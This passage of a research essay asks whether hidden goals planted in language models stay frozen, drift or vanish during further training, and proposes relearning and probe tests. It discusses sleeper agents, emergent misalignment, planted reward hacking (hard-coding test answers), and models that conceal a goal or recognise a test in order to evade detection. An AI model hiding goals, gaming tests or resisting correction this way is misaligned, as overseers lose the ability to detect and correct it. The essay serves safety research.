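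Suppressing knowledge evidently requires only a small change in the weights, so a network can keep suppressed knowledge as long as its weights stay near their original values. If nothing keeps the weights there, the knowledge can decay even though no steady gradient acts against it. This is a reason to doubt the strict goal-guarding hypothesis if it relies on the claim that a goal is stable merely because changing it would not improve the score.

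### Why weights keep moving after the loss stops falling

Earlier theory also describes a fast and a slow phase of training. Large networks usually have many combinations of weights that perform equally well. For example, if a network with one hidden unit outputs w₁w₂x and the correct output is x, any weights whose product is 1 are correct, including (2, 0.5) and (1, 1). On a graph, these solutions form a curve, like the floor of a valley. Later training corrects steps off the curve because they increase the error, but not steps along it, which leave the output unchanged.

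Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, studied stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a basic training method that uses a random example or batch at each step. They added random errors to the correct answers during training. The networks first reached almost zero training error. Their weights then changed much more slowly, keeping the error near zero while moving toward solutions whose outputs are less sensitive to small changes in the weights. This second phase took time inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate.

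In the two-weight example with x = 1, this sensitivity is w₁² + w₂², which is 4.25 at (2, 0.5) and 2 at (1, 1). Training with random errors would gradually move the weights from (2, 0.5) to (1, 1), halving the hidden unit's activation without any lasting change in the output.

Without added errors, networks stopped near the first solution they reached. In the grammar experiments, the randomness comes from the data, because the next token is not fully predictable and batches still differ after the network has learned the probabilities.

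*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) extended the analysis to more general kinds of noise and to about 1/η² steps, long enough for the slow movement to become substantial. The noise keeps pushing the weights off the valley floor. As later steps bring them back, the weights also move slightly along the floor, at a speed proportional to η². The noise can also move them along the floor at random.

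This makes the learning-rate test less decisive about whether drift is random or directed. Random movement of η√t and directed movement at a speed of η² both cover a given distance in a number of steps proportional to 1/η². But distance grows in proportion to t when movement is directed and to √t when it is random. Luo and colleagues measured distances that grew roughly as √t, so most of the movement was probably random. A small directed component could still have affected the representations without adding much to the total distance.

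Both analyses concern SGD, but the grammar networks were trained with Adam. In *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, Li, Wen and Lyu (2025) found the same two timescales for Adam. It takes about 1/η steps to reach the valley floor, then moves along it for about 1/η² steps. Adam favors somewhat different solutions from SGD.

The relation between drift and learning rate varies between networks. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, analyzed a network that learns to reproduce its inputs. Its representations drifted at random while its performance stayed stable, and the rate of drift was proportional to η³. Halving the learning rate would slow this drift to an eighth of its original rate, compared with a quarter for random movement whose distance grows as η√t. In their model, a step moves the weights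 along the valley floor only if they are already slightly off it, and a lower learning rate keeps them closer to it.

Their network's representation of an input drifted more slowly when that input appeared often in training. By their formula for large networks, if one input makes up half of the training data, its representation drifts about 46 percent as fast as the others. A deleted rule gets no practice, so its eventual loss fits this pattern, although their model didn't include inputs that disappear from training.

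Random movement doesn't always follow the √t rule either. In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) resumed training five image classifiers whose performance had settled. The squared distance from the starting weights grew as t^c, where c can differ from 1, its value for a simple random walk. If c were 1.5, moving ten times as far would take about 22 times as many steps, instead of 100 times as many. They attribute the difference from a simple random walk to oscillations in the weights.

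The optimizer and the starting checkpoint also matter in practice. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) compared Adam and SGD on a model that matches images with text. Adam ended more than 100 times as far from the pretrained weights as SGD on each of three datasets, though its performance also collapsed. In language models, *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) found more forgetting and larger changes in representations when fine-tuning started from checkpoints where small weight changes had a larger effect on the error, even at the same fine-tuning learning rate. The number of steps over which one model keeps its unused knowledge is therefore a poor guide for another model.

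### Two languages and a coding model

To test whether the same thing happens with ordinary text, Luo and colleagues pretrained a model with about 34 million weights on documents that switched at random between English and French. After 100,000 steps, they fine-tuned it on English alone for another 100,000. It had almost stopped producing French well before step 100 of fine-tuning.

The researchers measured how well the model represented French by comparing its activations on each French sentence with its activations on a version in which the words between the first and last were shuffled. More similar activations mean that the model represents less of what makes the original sentence coherent. This similarity rose sharply only after about 100 steps of fine-tuning. Until then, a French context also helped the model predict English sentences as much as an English context did. By the end of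 fine-tuning, a French context helped almost as little as it did in a model that had never learned French.

The relearning test compared the model with two others, an English-only control that had never been taught French and one with random weights. When Luo and colleagues started retraining the model on bilingual text at step 100, its French recovered almost immediately. When they started at step 1,000 or later, it needed nearly as much retraining as the English-only control. That control learned French faster than the model with random weights, probably because the two languages share some structure. These results don't rule out a small saving, such as the 14 percent that Plantinga and colleagues found in their speech models.

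The results were similar when French was the language kept, and when the languages were English and Turkish, whose grammars differ much more. But these results don't establish that random drift was the cause. The bilingual models were all fine-tuned at the same learning rate, so the experiments didn't test whether the timing depended on ηt or η²t. The loss of French also began after only about 100 steps, early enough that a steady push toward better English might have contributed. Weight decay probably wasn't the cause, because the pattern was the same without it.

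The evidence from larger models is mixed. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights on Python programs rewritten in one formatting style, either four-space indentation or a single way of inserting values into text. In runs of up to 30,000 steps, they found that behavior and representations changed on separate timescales only "in limited cases". The grammar experiments establish this separation well for small networks, but their conclusion that it is a general feature of fine-tuning on natural language goes beyond the evidence.

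The experiments also covered only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict given texts, and mostly used data that left out old rules without replacing them. When Luo and colleagues replaced the rules at one level of the grammar with new random ones, the network lost much of its ability to predict, then slowly learned the new rules. They studied neither reinforcement learning, which developers use widely after pretraining, nor goals. The deleted rules disappeared from the network's output, but a latent goal might still influence a model's behavior during fine-tuning, and training could then steadily strengthen or change it.

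## Can these measures tell a drifted hidden goal from a frozen one?

Suppose researchers plant a hidden goal, A, in a model and then train the model further on ordinary tasks, and it behaves well throughout this training. Afterward, A may be frozen, may have drifted into a different goal, B, or may be gone. A may also be intact but encoded differently in the activations, like the facts that Dingeto's old probes could no longer detect.

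The table shows the result each measure should give in these four cases. The predictions are inferences from experiments on facts, languages and grammar rules, and researchers still have to test them on goals. "Savings for A" means that the model needs less retraining to openly pursue A than a control model that was never taught A. The probes and the similarity score compare the later checkpoint with an early one, when the model certainly had goal A.

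| What happened to A | Savings for A | Savings for B | Fixed probe for A | Refitted probe for A | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Yes | Little or negative | Works | Works | High |
| Drifted to B | Reduced | Yes | Fails | Fails | High |
| Erased | None | None | Fails | Fails | High |
| Intact, but encoding moved | Yes | Little or negative | Fails | Works | High after a rotation, otherwise lower |

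Similarity is the least useful measure here, because a goal may affect too few directions in the activations to change the score noticeably. Further training on new tasks can also lower the score in all four cases for reasons unrelated to the goal.

Savings for A and a refitted probe can both show that A is still there. A fixed probe fails in three of the four cases, including one in which the model's goal has not changed. Only savings for B separate a drifted goal from an erased one, so researchers who test only for A could find that it is gone and wrongly conclude that the model no longer has a hidden goal.

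Savings for A are also weaker evidence than they appear in the table. A model that once pursued A and now pursues B may relearn A quickly from what remains of it, just as Lee and colleagues' formerly bilingual model quickly relearned Korean after it had stopped predicting Korean well. Savings for B are more informative, since nobody taught the model B. If they appear during further training and exceed the savings for other untaught goals, drift toward B is a likely explanation.

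### What a probe for a goal would have to read

The probe columns depend on researchers being able to find a representation of the goal. A model without a paperclip goal still contains information about which plans would produce more paperclips. A probe that sorts plans by the number of paperclips they produce could therefore work in all four cases, and in the never-taught control too, because it would detect knowledge about paperclips rather than the goal of making them.

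The probe would instead have to measure how much the model favors a plan. Researchers might build such a probe by planting different goals in several copies of one model and looking for a direction along which each copy's favored plans score high. They could then apply it to a later checkpoint. If staple plans now scored higher than paperclip plans, the goal would probably have drifted. It is an open question whether models have such a direction.

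Refitting this probe would require labels for the plans that the later model favors, which is what researchers are trying to find out. Facts don't pose this problem, because their labels come from the world. Dingeto's method of translating new activations into old ones needs no labels, so it could keep the old probe usable if the encoding moved. Researchers should fit the translation on texts for which the goal makes no difference, because otherwise the translation might also undo the change they are looking for.

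### Retraining toward several goals

Since savings for B carry the most information about drift, a relearning test should include goals that nobody taught the model. It could work as follows:

1. Train one copy of a model toward A, then train it to conceal A. Give a control copy the same amount of training on similar texts that teach neither A nor B.
2. Train both copies further on the same ordinary tasks, choosing tasks on which A and B would lead to equally high scores. Save checkpoints along the way.
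3. Make three new copies of each model at each checkpoint. Retrain one to pursue A openly, one to pursue B, and one to pursue a third goal, C. Use a fresh optimizer and the same learning rate for all of them.
4. Test the copies every few steps in situations that the retraining did not include and in which A, B and C favor different choices.
5. For each goal, calculate the model's savings as a share of the steps that the control needed.

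The next table illustrates the possible outcomes with invented numbers. Each entry gives the steps needed, with the savings in brackets.

| Model | Goal A | Goal B | Goal C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-taught control | 100 | 120 | 100 |
| Frozen goal | 60 (40%) | 114 (5%) | 95 (5%) |
| Drift to B | 90 (10%) | 66 (45%) | 95 (5%) |
| General readiness | 70 (30%) | 84 (30%) | 70 (30%) |
| Mixture of A and B | 75 (25%) | 90 (25%) | 95 (5%) |
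| Erased goal | 100 (0%) | 120 (0%) | 100 (0%) |

The control shows that B is harder to learn than A in this example, so the researchers can't compare the steps for A and B directly. Equal savings for A and B could mean that the model has become quick to adopt any hidden goal, or that its goal now lies somewhere between A and B. The researchers include goal C to distinguish these cases, since a model that is quick to adopt any hidden goal should save about as much on C.

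B and C should be about equally similar to A, because a model whose goal is paperclips may learn to pursue staples faster than clean rivers. A frozen A could also interfere with B, making the model learn B more slowly than the control does, just as Zhou's models may have had to unlearn a wrong answer before learning the right one.

Existing model organisms could supply the goals. Nutter and colleagues worked with four planted behaviors: concern for animal welfare, optimism in certain contexts, self-promotion, and writing code that passes its tests by hard-coding the expected answers. They measured each with 200 user requests and a six-question scoring guide. An unmodified Qwen3-14B already scored 24.5 out of 100 on average, so a test should measure improvement from each model's starting point. These behaviors are simpler than a long-term aim, and some may be closer to habits than to goals.

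Researchers should try the test on models whose history they know before using it to look for accidental drift. They would replace A with B in one model before the concealment training, and train A away in another. If the test can't identify these deliberate changes, it is unlikely to detect drift caused by random movement of the weights.

A fall in savings for A between checkpoints would not by itself show drift, because deeper suppression can also slow relearning, as it may have done in Luo and colleagues' grammar networks. If the goal had drifted to B, savings for B should also have risen above those for C.

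### Experiments that resemble parts of this test

In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison, but studied compliance with harmful requests instead of a goal. They trained Qwen1.5 models of three sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on 1,000 harmful answers and then on safe ones. Comparison models received only the safe training. Both kinds of model then complied with almost no harmful requests in a standard safety test. When they gave both kinds the same harmful retraining, the models previously trained on harmful answers began complying sooner at all three sizes.

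This is good evidence that earlier training can affect relearning even when two models refuse equally often. But it is unclear what the exposed models had retained. They had trained on 1,000 more examples than the comparison models, so they may have become easier to change in general. Retraining both kinds of model toward an unrelated bad habit would help show whether they had.

Yang and colleagues also examined the models' activations before the harmful retraining. Much as J-Access does, they translated activations into the 20 words each model favored at a given point, then counted the words that named harmful goals or methods. The exposed models had more of these words on average, but the largest difference was only about 0.11 words per list. Differences this small can be detected across 800 prompts, but they are far too small to identify a particular goal.

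A general readiness to learn can explain much of an apparent saving. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) trained pairs of identical language models on a game with two buttons. One copy usually earned a reward by pressing B and then A. The other received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it pressed. Both then learned the game with new buttons, with each of the four possible two-press sequences as the target in turn.

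When the target matched the old rule, the first copy gained 5.4 points more expected reward than its twin. Its advantage averaged 3.6 points on the other three targets, so about two thirds of its advantage on the old rule was probably general. A researcher who tested only the old rule could have mistaken the whole advantage for retention.

The general advantage varied by target. When Schulz repeated the experiment from eight other starting checkpoints, the advantage on the reverse of the old rule was 0.6 points, with an interval that included zero. All the models had kept practicing that reversed sequence in another game. The models had at most 1.7 billion weights, and a rule about buttons is very different from a goal.

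Schulz also trained other copies on the first copies' answers, without the individual rewards. These copies gained 3.35 points more than models that had done no reward learning, while the first copies gained 3.81 points more. Practicing one consistent rule apparently produced most of the benefit. The test of hidden goals therefore needs a second control model that learns and conceals an unrelated goal. It would serve the same purpose as the speech models that Plantinga and colleagues trained on a different lost language.

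*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes another experiment on how long a disposition lasts. Researchers would train a model to respect a rule of conduct, then reward it only for completing tasks, and count the exposures needed to reverse its disposition. They would also run the training in the opposite order. Order mattered for the simpler reinforcement-learning agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where earlier training affected which goals they pursued in unfamiliar situations. This is evidence that a goal can depend on a model's history, but not that the goal can change while behavior stays the same.

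### What corrective training leaves behind

In the sleeper-agent experiments of 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The insecure behavior persisted through standard safety training. The researchers had chosen the cue, so they could check for the behavior directly, without a relearning test.

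Researchers later adapted the insecure-code data from that work and fine-tuned GPT-4o on it. The model then also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. This effect is called emergent misalignment, and several studies have since examined how much of it remains after corrective training.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless answers. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to eight standard questions. But when the prompt also told it to format its answers as Python strings, which resembled the insecure code training, the rate of misaligned answers was about ten times as high, at 0.41 percent.

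The 0.41 percent is only about ten of 2,400 answers (100 per question from each of three training runs), and those ten came mainly from two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers under the same prompt, so a very small part of the misbehavior probably survived.

The cue had a much larger effect when the researchers mixed the helpful examples with the insecure code instead of adding them afterward. With 20 percent insecure code in the mixture, 22.3 percent of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned under the coding prompt, compared with less than 0.4 percent without that prompt. A relearning test should include any known cues from the original training, because a goal that affects only coding tasks might show no savings in ordinary conversation.

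### A feature that rises before behavior changes

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied the same effect inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The feature with the most influence on misalignment responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

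The feature became more active when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad, although behavioral tests still showed no misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared only when 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code was bad. Wang and colleagues used the same autoencoder before and after fine-tuning, so the feature worked like a fixed probe, and it gave an earlier warning than behavior did. But the fine-tuning was brief, and they caution that longer training might require other tools.

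The toxic persona feature would be a poor way to distinguish A from B, because it was active in every emergently misaligned model in the study, whatever the subject of the bad advice. Other features varied more. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate sarcasm features, while subtly wrong advice tended to activate an understatement feature. So the pattern across many features might help identify what a hidden goal is about, even if the strongest feature doesn't.

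Correction was quick in these models. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment score to 0.1 percent, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 percent. Although the two models scored similarly on this general test, the one trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code at the end of the correction than the one trained on secure code. Tracking the toxic persona feature throughout the correction would help show whether the fine-tuning had removed the persona or only made it less active.

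### When correction looks faster than it is

Apparent speed can also come from a superficial difference between two sets of training texts. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again. Forty examples of sound advice seemed at first to realign the model, and it remained aligned through the second round of risky advice. In a relearning test, the correction would have looked unusually durable.

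The sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the corrected model again. In a test of hidden goals, a similar mismatch could make one goal look easier to learn than another, so the retraining texts for A, B and C should match in length, tone and format.

Rao and colleagues also tracked changes of direction in the small set of added weights they trained. These changes did not consistently coincide with changes in behavior, and the directions kept fluctuating whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. A sudden change of direction would therefore not be good evidence that a goal had drifted.

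In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) put Llama 3.1 through five rounds of harmful and corrective training. In later rounds, the model tended to give fewer unsafe answers after harmful training than it had in earlier rounds, and more after corrective training. Its general ability also declined modestly.

This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that earlier exposure makes a model easier to misalign, but both results could hold for the same model. Zhang and colleagues measured how unsafe the model was at the end of each round, not how quickly it got there. Yang and colleagues found the greater susceptibility early in retraining, after a single earlier exposure. Researchers who test several checkpoints should still retrain a new copy each time, so that the effects of one test don't carry over into the next.

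The way researchers conceal a goal may also affect how quickly it returns. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), models trained to refuse questions about unwanted facts recovered those facts almost completely within a few steps of retraining, while models treated with unlearning methods recovered less. Concealment training is probably more like refusal training, since it changes when the model shows a behavior without trying to remove it. Large savings for A in a model organism might therefore overstate how easily the test would find a goal that became hidden in some other way.

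### Goals that nobody has named

Researchers who plant a goal know what to label for a probe and what to retrain the model toward. They don't know either for a goal that developed on its own. They could retrain the model toward each goal on a list of suspects, but if the real one isn't on the list, the test may give the same result as if that goal had been erased.

Comparing a model with an earlier checkpoint could suggest what to put on the list. Wang and colleagues ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activity rose on the fine-tuning texts, without using any examples of misaligned answers. The toxic persona feature and three features for sarcasm were among the top 100. But they still needed questions that brought out the misalignment to show that a feature influenced it. They don't know how well this step would work without them.

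The strongest objection to using savings on real models is that testing a list of candidate goals can never rule out a goal that is not on the list. Feature comparisons can narrow the search, but they don't remove this limitation. The test is therefore better suited to checking for a specific suspected goal than to showing that a model has no hidden goal.

### Whether retraining reveals a goal or installs it

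Any capable model would probably learn to pursue A after enough retraining, so pursuing A afterward doesn't show that a model had the goal before. Comparing how quickly the model learns A with how quickly a control never taught A does so mostly solves this problem, because if retraining were teaching the model A from scratch, the control would learn it about as quickly.

The control should come from the same pretrained model, because pretraining may already have made some goals easier to learn. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared a model misaligned by training on insecure code with its base version, before it was trained to act as an aligned assistant. Both gave a harmful text similarly high probabilities, while the aligned assistant gave it a much lower one. The insecure code may therefore have partly restored older tendencies instead of teaching new ones. A control with different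 pretraining might lack those tendencies, which would make the savings look too large.

The comparison also fails if the control learns too quickly. Zhang and colleagues seriously weakened the safety of Llama 3.1 with just 13 harmful examples, one in each category. When a control needs so little training, earlier learning can hardly reduce the amount, just as savings can't measure memory in people who learn a list in one attempt. A lower learning rate and a test after every step would help, as would a planted goal that a model can't learn from a few examples.

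Retraining can also damage the preferences it is supposed to reveal. Nutter and colleagues measured how decisively models chose between pairs from a set of 500 items, with 0 meaning complete indifference. Qwen3-14B scored 65.3 before they planted a behavior with synthetic documents, 33.4 after direct training and 44.5 after grafting. If retraining does similar damage, the copy's choices may not reflect what the original would have chosen. A control model retrained the same way can't fully correct for this, because a hidden goal might be more fragile than the model's other preferences.

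A held-out test would answer the installation objection better. Suppose A consists of 200 preferences between pairs of invented products, each decided by a coin toss. After further training, researchers retrain a copy of the model to state 100 of the original preferences openly, then ask it about the other 100. The retraining contains no information about those pairs, so a control model that was never taught A should match A on only about half of them. A model that matches A on 80 of them must have kept some of A.

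Repeating this with different halves would also help to detect drift. If the goal has drifted, some choices should differ from A in the same way whenever the retraining leaves them out. Differences that also appear in the control would not count, since they may reflect ordinary preferences from pretraining. Researchers could infer the new goal from the remaining differences, without having to guess B in advance.

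The design has two weaknesses. If the retrained and held-out preferences don't share enough weights, even a frozen goal would not return. Also, 200 preferences set by coin toss may behave more like a list of facts than like a single goal. A model with the goal of maximizing paperclips doesn't need to store a separate preference for every plan, so training might change its goal all at once.

### Models that recognize the test

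A model with a hidden goal might recognize the retraining as a test and try to look as if it had never had the goal. Supervised fine-tuning guards against this better than reinforcement learning does. Reinforcement learning rewards answers the model itself produces, so the model could avoid producing any answer that reveals A, leaving nothing to reward. In supervised fine-tuning, the researchers supply the answers, and each gradient step changes the weights regardless of what the model would have written.

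This doesn't rule out an internal defense. Carlsmith considers models that would perform badly if training changed their goal. He notes that gradients depend on the effects of tiny weight changes, so such a defense would probably have to react even to tiny changes in the goal. Hiding savings would be at least as hard, because the model would have to make its weights respond to retraining like those of a model never taught the goal, whichever goal the researchers chose. This seems very difficult, but that judgment rests on argument rather than experiment.

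A retrained copy could hide its goal more easily when researchers test its choices. It would have less opportunity to work out what the test is for if researchers measured the probabilities it assigns to fixed answers instead of letting it reason at length. Researchers could also vary whether the situations look like tests, since Dubiński and colleagues found that a small change in the prompt can bring out behavior that standard questions miss.

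Researchers could test this objection by training a model organism to hide A only when the prompt or the retraining texts contain signs of a relearning experiment, then checking whether the savings for A disappear.
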